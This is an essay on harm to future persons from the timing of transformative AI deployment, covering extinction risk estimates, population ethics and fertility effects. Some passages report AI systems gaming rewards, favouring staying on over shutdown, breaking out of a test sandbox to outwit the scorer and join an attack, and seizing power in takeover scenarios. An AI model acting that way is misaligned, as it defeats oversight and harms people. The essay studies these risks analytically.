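# Harm to future persons and the risks of transformative AI

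## The decision, the people it affects and the terms needed

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Anyone who decides whether or when to deploy it also affects who will be born, how many people will live, how well they will live, and whether there will be later generations at all. Philosophers have studied such choices since the 1970s, mostly through examples from medicine and the use of natural resources. The range of outcomes is unusually wide with AI, since one decision might greatly lengthen the lives of people now alive or kill all of them.

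The definition is deliberately loose. It follows Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, who in 2016 proposed the comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) quotes Karnofsky but uses a stricter test, on which unaided machines must do every economically valuable task better than humans. An AI system that ended ageing but left half of all jobs to people would pass Karnofsky's test but fail the stricter one. Karnofsky's test is more useful for questions about future population, because births and deaths depend on how much the world changes, regardless of who does the work. Public debate is more often about superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence, which would almost certainly be transformative if anyone used it.

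### The people affected

A decision about deployment affects three groups. *Existing people* are alive now. *People born either way* do not exist yet but will be born whichever option the decision-maker picks. *Contingent people* will exist only if the decision goes a particular way. The last two groups together are *future persons*, people who do not exist yet but will or might exist later.

Probably very few of the people alive in 2100 will be among those born either way. Each person grows from one particular egg and one particular sperm, so a couple who conceive a month later have a different child. A technology on the scale of the industrial revolution would change where people work, whom they meet, how long they stay fertile and when they decide to have children. Those changes would soon affect most couples, and their children would in turn meet different partners. The people born either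 way are therefore mostly those already conceived or soon to be, and their share of births shrinks each year after the decision. Contingent people also raise the non-identity problem, the difficulty of saying whom a choice harms when the people who suffer its effects would not have existed without it.

A decision can change which people exist without changing how many, or it can change the number too. Extinction is the extreme case, in which there are no later people, and it makes it unclear who counts as born either way. If deployment killed everyone next week, a child due next month would never be born. On a strict reading, then, any option with a risk of immediate extinction makes every future person contingent. A more workable convention is to count someone as born either way if they would be born under each option so long as no catastrophe came first. By that convention, the child due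 next month is not contingent.

### The five-year case

In a hypothetical case, a government can allow or forbid the deployment of transformative AI. It can allow deployment now, with a 10% chance that the AI causes human extinction, or wait five years and allow it then, when the chance will be 6%. If deployment succeeds, people get very long and healthy lives. About 8.2 billion people are alive, and about 170,000 die each day.

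| | Deploy now | Wait five years |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction | 10% | 6% |
| Chance of success | 90% | 94% |
| Deaths from ordinary causes before deployment | none | about 310 million |

The 10%, the 6% and the five years are made up. Nobody has measured such quantities, and published guesses at the risk run from zero to near certainty. The other two inputs are rounded real figures. The number of daily deaths is the one the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) uses in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper on when to launch superintelligence if only existing people count. At that rate, about 62 million people die in a year and 310 million in five years. Earlier deployment would not save all of them, since new treatments take time to reach patients and some accidents would kill people despite any treatment. Even so, both waiting and going ahead put lives at risk.

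The case is simplified. One government decides for the whole world, on one day, and no rival might deploy in the meantime. No war or pandemic threatens humanity's survival during the five years. Deployment ends in either extinction or success. Bostrom also assumes a single moment of launch. He concedes that real deployment may be a gradual process spread across the economy, but expects the same considerations to apply. That seems right for the basic tradeoff between risk and delay. It is less convincing on who decides, because a government that waits may leave the launch to somebody more reckless, and then the 6% no longer applies.

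### Welfare and catastrophe

*Welfare* means how well a person's life goes for that person. Philosophers disagree about whether it consists of pleasure and freedom from suffering, the satisfaction of desires, or a list of goods such as health, knowledge and friendship. A long and healthy life does well on all of these accounts, so we can consider the five-year case without settling the dispute.

It does need two other things from the concept. The first is a way to compare lives that differ in both length and quality. Bostrom does this by giving one weight to a year of life before superintelligence and another to a year after it. The second is a zero point, below which a life is bad for the person who lives it. Without a zero point, nobody could say whether additional lives make an outcome better or worse, or whether some futures would be worse than one with no lives in it.

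An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have become. This definition is close to the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 description of existential risks as threats to humanity's long-term potential. Growiec and Prettner explain that such risks include futures in which humans survive but remain permanently in a drastically inferior state. Extinction would leave no future persons, but after the other kind of catastrophe there may be billions of them over many centuries, all living much worse than they might have. The five-year case includes only extinction, which keeps the arithmetic simple but makes its picture of the danger too narrow.

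### Person-affecting and impersonal views

Suppose the government deploys the AI, which then kills everyone. About 8.2 billion people die. Nobody is born afterwards either, and moral views differ on how to assess that.

On a *person-affecting view*, the welfare of people whose existence depends on the choice gives no reason, or less reason, to create them. If nobody is alive in 2200, the people who would have lived then never exist, so their absence is not a misfortune for anyone. On an *impersonal view*, an outcome can be better or worse without being better or worse for any particular person, so a future full of good lives can be better than an empty one. Neither view permits carelessness toward later generations. Someone who sees no reason to create a happy child can still object to poisoning the water of a child who will exist anyway.

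Bostrom uses "person-affecting" more narrowly, for a perspective that considers only the interests of existing people, and "impersonal" for one that extends to all possible future generations. The child due next month counts in full under the broader definition given above, but not at all under his. The narrower version is easier to calculate with, and the stake of existing people is worth working out separately. But a result that holds when only existing people count may not hold for someone who has doubts about creating extra people but not about the claims of those already on the way.

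The choice of view affects even the comparisons people use. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California at Berkeley, likened the pursuit of superintelligence to Russian roulette in the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Bostrom thinks that comparison is misplaced and prefers to compare the situation to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The operation may kill the patient or give them many more years, but without it they will die before long.

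The surgical comparison is fair for each existing person taken individually, since everyone alive will die of something, most of them within decades. Humanity as a whole is not known to face a similarly certain end. It does face other dangers, which Bostrom expects to grow as other powerful technologies arrive, but it might also survive for a very long time without superintelligence. Someone with an impersonal view will give that possibility great weight, while someone who counts only existing people will give it almost none.

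### The argument over timing in 2026

Real decision-makers face similar choices, though with less certain odds. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable models, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses "pacing" to mean moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified level of capability. On that definition, pacing is a decision about timing, as in the five-year case.

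In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry should slow its gains in capability without halting them. He said that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if researchers used the time to advance safety. His rivals responded quickly, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match Amodei's offer to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI wrote that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction but said the details needed work.

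By early December, proposals to slow or stop AI development ranged from a wait of weeks to a permanent ban. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a stop or a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He suggested that legislators instead set speed limits, possibly including a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to build more advanced successors, as Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. More than two dozen academics wanted a stop of perhaps ten years, which governments would enforce by ending production of the chips that can train frontier models. Two of them explained the plan in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. The Associated Press reported that Senator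 Bernie Sanders had proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, while President Trump resisted anything that might hinder the industry.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each successive threshold of capability, however long that takes. Under the five-year wait in the invented case, by contrast, the government commits itself to a date and accepts whatever risk remains then.

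The debate also draws attention to the invented case's most important assumption, that five years of waiting will lower the risk from 10% to 6%. Amodei objects to comparing AI development to a throw of dice with fixed odds, because the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. If he is right, a delay that nobody uses for safety work might not lower the risk at all. Even a delay used for safety work might not lower it. In a letter quoted in the Straits Times article *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the British government's AI Security Institute warned that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. The four-point fall is best read as a supposition that safety work succeeds, made so that the moral questions can be discussed with definite numbers.

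### The steps of the assessment

Weighing the government's choice starts with identifying the possible outcomes, including those other than extinction and success, and their probabilities. The next step is to estimate how many people would live under each outcome and decide whether to count AI systems as well. Using these totals to judge the choice depends on three further questions: whether a choice can harm people who owe their existence to it, whether extinction is worse than the deaths it causes, and how to rank populations of different sizes. Once these questions are answered, or at least the rival answers are laid out, one can add up the welfare in each outcome, first for existing people alone and then with future generations included. Rights and duties need a separate check because a sum of welfare can hide them. Reasonable people will still hold different moral views, so the government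 also needs a way to act while they disagree.

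## Listing the outcomes and their probabilities

Real deployment could have more outcomes than the two in the five-year case. To add up their value, a decision-maker has to put each possible future under exactly one heading. Otherwise a war between automated armies that ends in permanent dictatorship might count as both a catastrophe and a tyranny, and the probabilities would add up to more than 100%.

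Sorting futures by outcome, regardless of cause, avoids this. We pick a date, say a hundred years after deployment, and ask the questions below in order, stopping at the first yes. The third question concerns *lock-in*, a state of society, good or bad, that becomes very hard for later generations to change.

| Question | Outcome | People alive at deployment | Later people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are all humans dead? | Extinction | Lose the rest of their lives | None, or none after the catastrophe |
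| Are more lives bad than good for those who live them? | Great suffering | Many suffer, perhaps for longer than a natural lifespan | Exist, mostly with lives below the zero point |
| Is society stuck in a drastically worse state, or outside human control? | Bad lock-in | Some may die in a takeover; the rest may be comfortable or oppressed | Exist, but cannot change their situation |
| Did the transition kill at least a tenth of humanity? | Catastrophe with survivors | Many die and the rest lose much | Exist, in smaller numbers at first, and may recover |
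| None of these | Good transition | Most gain, some of them very long and healthy lives | Exist, and can still correct mistakes |

The order of the rows matters when a future fits more than one. If a pandemic kills half of humanity and the survivors fall under a tyranny that nobody can ever remove, the future counts as a bad lock-in, because the fourth row includes only catastrophes from which people might recover. The date also matters, because humans could live under the control of AI systems for decades before dying out. The threshold of one tenth is a convention. The last row is labeled "good", but that overstates how well some of its futures go, since it includes even a century of unrest that does no lasting damage.

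### Paths to each outcome

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, describe five routes to omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans, and illustrate each with a story of how it could happen. They sort the routes by who intends to kill: nobody, a state, an institution such as a company, a few individuals, or an AI system. They don't assign probabilities to the stories. Because omnicide includes the killing of almost all humans, some of the stories might leave survivors.

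Humanity could go extinct without anyone intending to kill. In one scenario, robots take over most jobs, gain legal rights and come to outnumber humans as consumers and voters. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing crops. People protest, but they have too little money or political power to get the land back, and within a few years most of the remaining humans starve. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that humans live far apart and differ in how much they depend on modern infrastructure, so a process that wrecks the world's institutions would need some further mechanism to kill the survivors. In this scenario, that mechanism is the robots' demand for land, which would have to reach subsistence farmers in remote valleys as well as city dwellers.

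A company could cause a catastrophe that leaves survivors. In another of the stories, robotics firms and governments drift into armed conflict, and one firm secretly develops a lethal pathogen along with a vaccine for its own staff. It releases the pathogen and tries to bargain with the vaccine, but this fails and most humans die within months. If the vaccine works, the employees live, and what follows depends on whether so few people can rebuild.

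The story of an AI that intends to kill includes a bad lock-in before its ending. A social media system obtains a copy of a more general AI, and together they seize the internet and many of the world's robots. A war follows between people who accept the new rulers and people who reject them. The survivors lead pleasant, entertaining lives under AI control until the rulers no longer need them and turn them into raw material. If the story ended before that last step, it would describe people who live well from day to day but have permanently lost control of their future. How bad that is depends on whether self-government matters beyond its effect on welfare. A human dictatorship that used AI to watch everyone would belong in the same row, though people's lives would probably be less pleasant.

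None of the five stories ends in great suffering, but in one of them people compete to commit atrocities in simulated worlds, including torturing simulated people. If the simulated people could feel, this would itself be great suffering. It is also easy to imagine great suffering among humans alone. A ruler whose machines do all the work and all the policing no longer needs healthy or willing subjects, and has little practical reason to relieve their misery. On most accounts of welfare, a large enough future of this kind is worse than extinction, so a list of outcomes that stops at extinction leaves out the worst case.

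In Growiec and Prettner's good transition, an AI whose goals match human flourishing runs a fully automated economy. They expect output to grow by 20 to 30% a year, about as fast as computing hardware has grown. At that rate, output would double in under four years.

### What the surveys asked

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the newest results from the longest-running survey of AI researchers. The answers date from December 2024, though the results came out only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, gives the details. Invitations went to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI research venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. The main question was how likely future progress in AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment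 of the human species". The mean answer was 18.3% and the median 10%. Across three versions of the question, with 1,489 answers, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered the same question in the 2023 round, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The doubling of the median to 10% exaggerates the change. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and only 51% of the newer answers were at or above 10%, so lower answers from a few dozen respondents could have put the median below 10%. The mean rose by about two points.

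The Forecasting Research Institute collects predictions from experts, experienced forecasters and the public, then tracks their accuracy. In late spring 2026, it asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, calls the institute's polling the best attempt at such forecasts that Bloomberg knows of. It concludes that AI will "probably not" kill everyone, but that the odds remain worrying. The institute's question covers extinction and many catastrophes with survivors. Unlike the AI Impacts question, it leaves out a takeover in which few people die, so even identical percentages from the two would measure different things.

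*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a third threshold. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They thought that if business continued as usual, 18 of the risks each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A million deaths is about 0.01% of the world's population, so these figures are almost no help in estimating the probability of extinction. The probabilities also can't be added together, which would give 180% even at 10% for each of the 18 risks, because the risks overlap. A single disaster can involve a cyberattack, a weapon and a race between companies.

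Sources that seem to confirm each other sometimes rely on the same evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, lists the paper on the 2023 AI Impacts survey among its references, so a reader who finds the survey in both places has still seen only one survey. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the survey's question and got a median answer of 10.0%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models learned from human writing, in which the 10% figure is common, so their agreement is probably better evidence about that writing than about the risk.

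Individual estimates vary much more widely. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, by the mathematician Klainerman (2026), collects three from people who work or have worked at the leading companies. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the probability of extinction at more than 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts it at about 50% but gives no time frame. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that "Nobody knows how to estimate it". Growiec and Prettner had earlier listed Hinton at about 50%, which is compatible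 with the lower figure because the question they used usually covers the whole century.

### Why the estimates differ

The spread comes partly from these differences in outcome, period and condition, and partly from who answers. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's mean estimate before the talk was 50.5%, roughly three times the researchers' mean in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes much of the gap to the audience having chosen to attend, though the question was also worded slightly differently. Selection can also lower the estimates. Researchers who think AI is dangerous may leave the field or never enter it, and AI Impacts probably reaches too few people at the leading companies, which now publish less at the venues it draws on. In a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their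 main concern when asked an open question. As Portfolio observes, this is consistent with the AI Impacts figures, because someone can take a 10% risk seriously and still worry more often about other things.

The wording of a survey question can greatly change the forecasts. The AI Impacts respondents gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than humans, but they gave 2098 when asked when machines could automate every occupation. The answers are 56 years apart, though the two questions seem to describe nearly the same event. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the framing of the extinction question. Given this sensitivity to wording, a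 median of 10% for an unprecedented event should have wide error bars.

The answers are also getting old. In December 2024, 34% of respondents preferred faster development and 34% preferred slower. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described a newer survey of AI researchers, in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. The surveys used different samples and questions, so the comparison only hints that opinion has changed.

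People also disagree about the substance. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to find out where. They used several language models to break down what guests said about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and March 2026 into chains of premises. They then compared optimistic chains with pessimistic ones to find root disagreements, which would remain even if the two sides agreed on everything else. On existential risk, claims about cause and effect made up 40.1% of root disagreements and forecasts 25.7%, both well above the shares expected from the mix of premises. Disagreements about values made up 11.1%, below the expected share.

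Two computer scientists in the sample, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, both regard extinction as unacceptable but disagree about how AI will develop. LeCun thinks powerful AI will arrive gradually and that good AI systems will help to contain bad ones. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves, and thinks humanity will get no second chance after a failure. Evidence could in principle narrow this gap. But the podcast guests often didn't state their values, and the models had to infer 42.5% of the value premises. Two people who agree that extinction is unacceptable may also disagree sharply about how many ordinary deaths a government should accept to make it less likely.

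### The argument from power-seeking

Much of the case for a high risk depends on the causal claim that advanced AI systems will seek power. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the argument in six steps, all meant to hold by 2070.

1. It will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that act on goals.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Building systems with the right goals will be much harder than building ones with wrong goals that still look attractive to deploy.
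4. Some of the systems with wrong goals will seek power over humans.
5. The problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Steps 3 and 4 draw on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will all tend to pursue it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that this conflates three claims of very different strength: that power is useful for many goals, that many agents will seek some of it, and that many agents will seek so much that success would permanently disempower humanity. The first two may be true, but the argument needs the third. Thorstad writes that money would help with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

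Those who expect AI systems to lack such scruples point to training that went wrong. One system, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, started collecting keys. Thorstad replies that these are small failures in simple systems, and that language models understand far more about what people want. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, it said it would not and gave the right moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a model's answer to a hypothetical question may not match what it does when it acts on its own.

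There is also a mathematical argument, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In a simplified case, an agent can end up in one of four states, each with a different reward, and one of the states is being switched off. If the rewards are shuffled among the states in every possible way, being switched off has the highest reward in only a quarter of the shuffles. In that sense most goals favour staying on. Thorstad suggests replacing the off state with a closed region of many harmless states, in which the agent does something like counting sheep. With nine such states and the three others, the highest reward is in the harmless region in three quarters of the shuffles. If this trick would work, the danger is easy to remove, and if a clever agent would see through it, we learn little about how agents behave by counting states. An agent also acts on the values its training gave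 it, not on shuffled ones, and wanting to stay on is very different from wanting to rule.

This is a strong objection to the general argument, but it does not show that the risk is low. Thorstad himself concludes that the argument needs more substantive assumptions about how the systems work, learn and are trained. Someone who thinks the risk is high can try to supply them by pointing out that companies train systems to finish long tasks, that competition penalises systems that hold back, and that training may reward results more reliably than restraint.

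The attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 gives this reply some support. During a cyber test, OpenAI's agents broke out of their isolated environment, and about 700 of some 1,200 joined in the attack. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that they did so mainly to learn how the test scored them and to outwit it. These capable systems took access that nobody had given them, which goes well beyond the examples of the tomatoes and keys. But they were not trying to control humanity, and the incident does not establish that similar systems would try to.

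Another reply is that some routes to harm don't depend on the argument from power-seeking, so an estimate of the total risk has to include them even if that argument fails completely. Four of the five routes that Critch and Tsimerman describe involve no AI that intends to kill, and in the starvation story no one has to plan a takeover. Growiec and Prettner likewise expect people to hand decisions to AI voluntarily, because those who don't will lose to competitors who do.

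### Two errors in using the numbers

The AI Impacts median of 10% covers both human extinction and outcomes where humans survive but permanently lose control. Suppose a researcher who answers 10% thinks there is a 3% chance of extinction and a 7% chance of surviving without control. With 8.2 billion people alive, a 3% chance of extinction means 246 million expected deaths (the number of deaths multiplied by their probability). Treating the whole 10% as extinction gives 820 million. It also leaves out everyone born later in the 7% scenario, where billions of people may live under whatever regime has taken over. This mistake is common even in careful work. Growiec and Prettner cite Toby Ord's figure of one in six as the probability of human extinction by 2100, but Ord was estimating existential catastrophe, a wider category. The survey median also doesn't support the invented 10% in the five-year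 case, although the two numbers match.

The other error is to use the level of risk where the decision calls for the change in risk. What waiting achieves is

*chance of extinction if the government deploys now − chance of extinction if it waits*.

In the five-year case, waiting lowers the risk of extinction by four percentage points, from 10% to 6%, which avoids 328 million expected deaths. Crediting the wait with the full 10% would overstate its benefit by a factor of two and a half. The benefit depends on how far the risk falls, so a high risk does not by itself favour waiting. If the chance of extinction is 50% now and would still be 50% in five years, the wait gains nothing on this count. If it is 2% now and would fall to 1%, the wait avoids 82 million expected deaths.

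Totals that include other dangers can also be misread as the amount of risk that stopping AI would remove. In February 2025, forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 9%, with about eight percentage points of it from AI. Even a permanent, perfectly enforced ban on AI could remove only those eight points, and it might increase the remaining risk if AI would have helped against pandemics or war.

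Most published estimates don't include both probabilities needed for the subtraction, one with a policy and one without. The AI Impacts question doesn't specify a policy, so each respondent has to guess how much safety work and regulation there will be. Williams gives a probability of 70% assuming there will be none, but no matching figure for a world with regulation.

The change also has to cover every outcome on the list. In this variant of the five-year case, which uses invented numbers, waiting makes extinction less likely but gives some government or company time to entrench itself.

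| Outcome | Deploy now | Wait five years | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 10% | 6% | −4 |
| Great suffering | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| Bad lock-in | 4% | 7% | +3 |
| Catastrophe with survivors | 5% | 4% | −1 |
| Good transition | 80% | 82% | +2 |

A question that combined extinction with permanent disempowerment would cover the first three rows, whose combined probability falls by only one point with the wait, from 15% to 14%. The probability of extinction alone falls by four points. On these figures, whether the wait is worthwhile depends heavily on how much worse extinction is than a bad lock-in.

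## Estimating how many people will live

To calculate the expected number of lives, the government has to estimate how many people would live in each outcome, as well as how likely each outcome is. Extinction would leave no future people, but in any other outcome the number depends on births, lifespans and, after a catastrophe, whether later generations make up the loss.

Population size depends on yearly births and average lifespan, both of which AI could change. If the same number of children are born every year, the population settles at yearly births times average lifespan, so 100 million births a year and 80-year lives give 8 billion people.

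### AI and births

*Artificial intelligence and fertility* (Adserà, 2025) describes how AI could affect family formation over the next 20 years through jobs, reproductive medicine, the search for a partner, and people's ideas about parenthood. The essay reviews other researchers' work and is mostly about gaps between men and women and between education groups. It does not estimate total births.

The best evidence is on how employment affects births. Many studies have found that unemployment and insecure contracts lower birth rates, and when manufacturing jobs disappeared, marriages and births fell, especially among less educated men. Predicting whose jobs AI will take and whose it will improve is much harder. Adserà cites an International Monetary Fund report that found women and more educated workers are more likely to hold jobs highly exposed to AI, but that many of these jobs could also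 benefit from it. Births could rise or fall, depending on couples' incomes and the gap between men's and women's pay.

Parents also need time. AI scheduling might mean flexible hours or demands around the clock. At home, machines might do more of the chores. Lehdonvirta and colleagues asked 65 AI researchers in Japan and the UK how much domestic work machines could take over within ten years. The researchers' average estimate was 39% of the time now spent on it, with 44% for housework but only 28% for care. These forecasts may be wrong, and parents might not use the free time to have more children. Household appliances saved women many hours in the twentieth century, which helped more of them take paid jobs.

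Fertility clinics use AI to select embryos and plan ovarian stimulation, and phone apps use it to predict ovulation. The data on assisted reproduction are mainly about access. Its use differs by education in Denmark, France, Spain, the UK and the US, though the size of the difference varies by country. Whether AI will raise success rates enough to affect a country's number of births is conjecture.

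Data on the search for a partner come from online dating, which has been the most common way for American couples to meet since 2013. In Germany, highly educated women who looked for partners offline married at lower rates than other women, but those who looked online married at higher rates. Couples who met online also share routine housework more equally, which might make women more willing to have children. These findings involve platforms that use recommendation algorithms, but they don't isolate the algorithms' effects. Adserà expects more sophisticated algorithms to pair people of similar education even more often, leaving some less educated people without a partner, but this is an extrapolation.

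Of these channels, researchers have the least data on how social media feeds and search engines influence what people believe about the right age for parenthood or the cost of a child. Adserà considers it unclear whether such information helps or harms people's decisions, and asks for research on whether it changes how many children they want or have.

Chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners may also lower birth rates. The Institute for Family Studies' *What Will Artificial Intelligence Do to Birthrates?* argues that they will draw young people away from dating while AI also cuts graduates' wages. Daniel Hess, who wrote it, is a pronatalist (he wants people to have more children) and admits that "the jury is still out". He has no data on people who use AI companions. He relies on precedents such as television and contraception, and on the Amish, among whom the groups that avoid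 phones completely have the most children. But those groups probably differ from other Amish groups in many other ways that affect family size.

### Robots and iPhones

Industrial robots are the nearest precedent for machines that take over work. Adserà cites a US study by Anelli, Giuntella and Stella (2024), which found that the spread of robots worsened men's job prospects, made them less attractive as husbands and raised the share of births outside marriage. Matysiak, Bellani and Bogusz (2023) found that the effects of robots on regional birth rates in Europe were ambiguous and varied with people's education and the number of children they already had. Neither result necessarily applies to AI, which also affects office work and many jobs that women hold.

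Recent evidence on a consumer technology, the iPhone, provides firmer numbers. Myers and Hooper (2026), in *Is the iPhone Birth Control?*, estimated the phone's effect on births. From June 2007 to February 2011, Americans could use an iPhone only with an AT&T contract, and AT&T's mobile broadband reached only some counties. Myers and Hooper compared 914 counties where AT&T covered more than 90% of the population with 1,399 where it covered less than 10%, leaving out the 794 in between. The covered counties were far more urban, with an average of 66% of their population in urban areas, against 28% in the others. To make the comparison fairer, they reweighted the uncovered counties, once to match the covered counties' characteristics and once to match their birth rates before the iPhone.

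Access to the iPhone reduced births by 4.5 to 8.0% among women aged 15 to 19 and by 3.2 to 6.6% among those aged 20 to 24, with smaller reductions at older ages. Myers and Hooper ran the same test on areas covered by Verizon and Sprint, which did not yet sell the iPhone, and found no effect, so mobile coverage in general is less likely to explain the result. Surveys from the same period also fit the idea that people with smartphones met in person less and had less sex.

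Scaled to the whole country, the estimates attribute to the iPhone 33 to 52% of the fall in the general fertility rate (births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44) between 2007 and 2011. The rate kept falling after 2011 and by 2024 was 22% below its 2007 level, but the estimated share does not cover that later fall.

The working paper has not been peer-reviewed, and Axios' *The iPhone lowered the birth rate, new paper finds* (2026) points out that areas with AT&T coverage may have differed in other ways that made births fall faster. The study also found no effect among Black women, which any general explanation based on phones and loneliness would have to account for. But Android phones reached many of the counties without AT&T coverage from late 2009, so the comparison may understate the effect of smartphones on births.

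None of this evidence measures AI's effect on births. The iPhone's estimated effect was largest among teenagers and women in their early twenties, and the decline in American births since 2007 has been sharpest for unintended ones. A phone that keeps teenagers at home can prevent accidental pregnancies without changing how many children people want. An AI companion might do the same, or it might replace a long-term partner, which would affect births at later ages too. If the iPhone result holds up, it shows that a product can noticeably lower a country's births within four years without anyone intending it.

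### A model of AI and family size

Economists also use models to study this question. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Wabenga Yango, 2026) describes an economy of workers and retirees in which wages, interest rates and family size adjust to one another. Workers decide how much to save and how many children to have, and each child takes up about 19% of a worker's time. Firms use labour, ordinary capital such as buildings, and a separate stock of AI capital.

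When AI becomes more productive in this model, wages rise, which affects births in two ways. Workers can afford more children (the income effect), but they lose more pay for each hour away from work (the substitution effect). The income effect is slightly stronger. An improvement in AI that immediately raises output by about 0.11% raises wages by about 0.027% and fertility only marginally. A small rise in the chance of surviving into retirement lowers fertility by about 0.2%, because workers save more for old age and spend less time on children. An AI that also extended life would therefore have opposing effects on births.

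The result for AI depends on how easily firms can replace workers with it, as measured by the elasticity of substitution, which Wabenga Yango sets at 2. Above about 3.03, AI lowers wages, and the effect on fertility can reverse. Wabenga Yango considers such values implausible, since most estimates of how easily capital replaces labour are between 0.4 and 1.3. But those estimates are based on past machines. AI that met Growiec and Prettner's stricter test, by doing every valuable task better than people, would be close to a perfect substitute for workers. In that case, the model's equations imply that wages don't rise and probably fall.

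The model is also meant for small disturbances. The AI improvement it simulates fades over time, whereas a transformative one would last. The model assumes that each household produces two in the next generation, so the workforce doubles every generation, while in reality two children per couple roughly replace their parents. It is useful for showing why higher wages need not mean more children, but its numbers are unsuitable for forecasting the population after deployment.

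### Longer lives with few births

The effect of longer lives on population size is easier to calculate. Kuruc and Manley, in *The ethics, economics, and demographics of delaying aging*, consider a treatment that delays ageing by 20 years. If a population has equal numbers of people at every age up to 80, when everyone dies, then extending lives to 100 eventually adds 20 age groups of the same size. This makes the population 25% larger with the same number of births each year.

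The gain is temporary if birth rates are low. In the 2022 United Nations projections that Kuruc and Manley use, world population peaks in 2086 and then shrinks because each generation has too few children to replace itself. Giving everyone the treatment in 2050 would delay the peak and the decline that follows until around 2100.

Success in the five-year case might bring much longer lives than that. Suppose couples have 1.5 children on average, all of whom survive to adulthood. Each generation is then three quarters as large as the one before. After a generation of 2 billion come generations of 1.5 billion, 1.125 billion and so on, and however long this continues, the total approaches but never exceeds

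*2 billion ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 8 billion*.

This population shrinks towards zero if people die after a normal lifespan, and grows towards a limit of 8 billion if nobody dies. With two children per couple and no deaths, it would grow by 2 billion every generation. A cure for ageing therefore leads to unlimited growth only if births stay high enough.

These calculations hold the number of children fixed, which may be wrong. A treatment that kept people fertile for longer might lead some to start a second family at 70 and others to put off having children for decades.

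Deploying now might save up to 310 million people, about 4% of the population. But Kuruc and Manley note that most of the people who die each year are over 70, an age group that makes up 12% of the population. Saving them would add few births unless the treatment also restored their fertility.

### Recovery after a catastrophe

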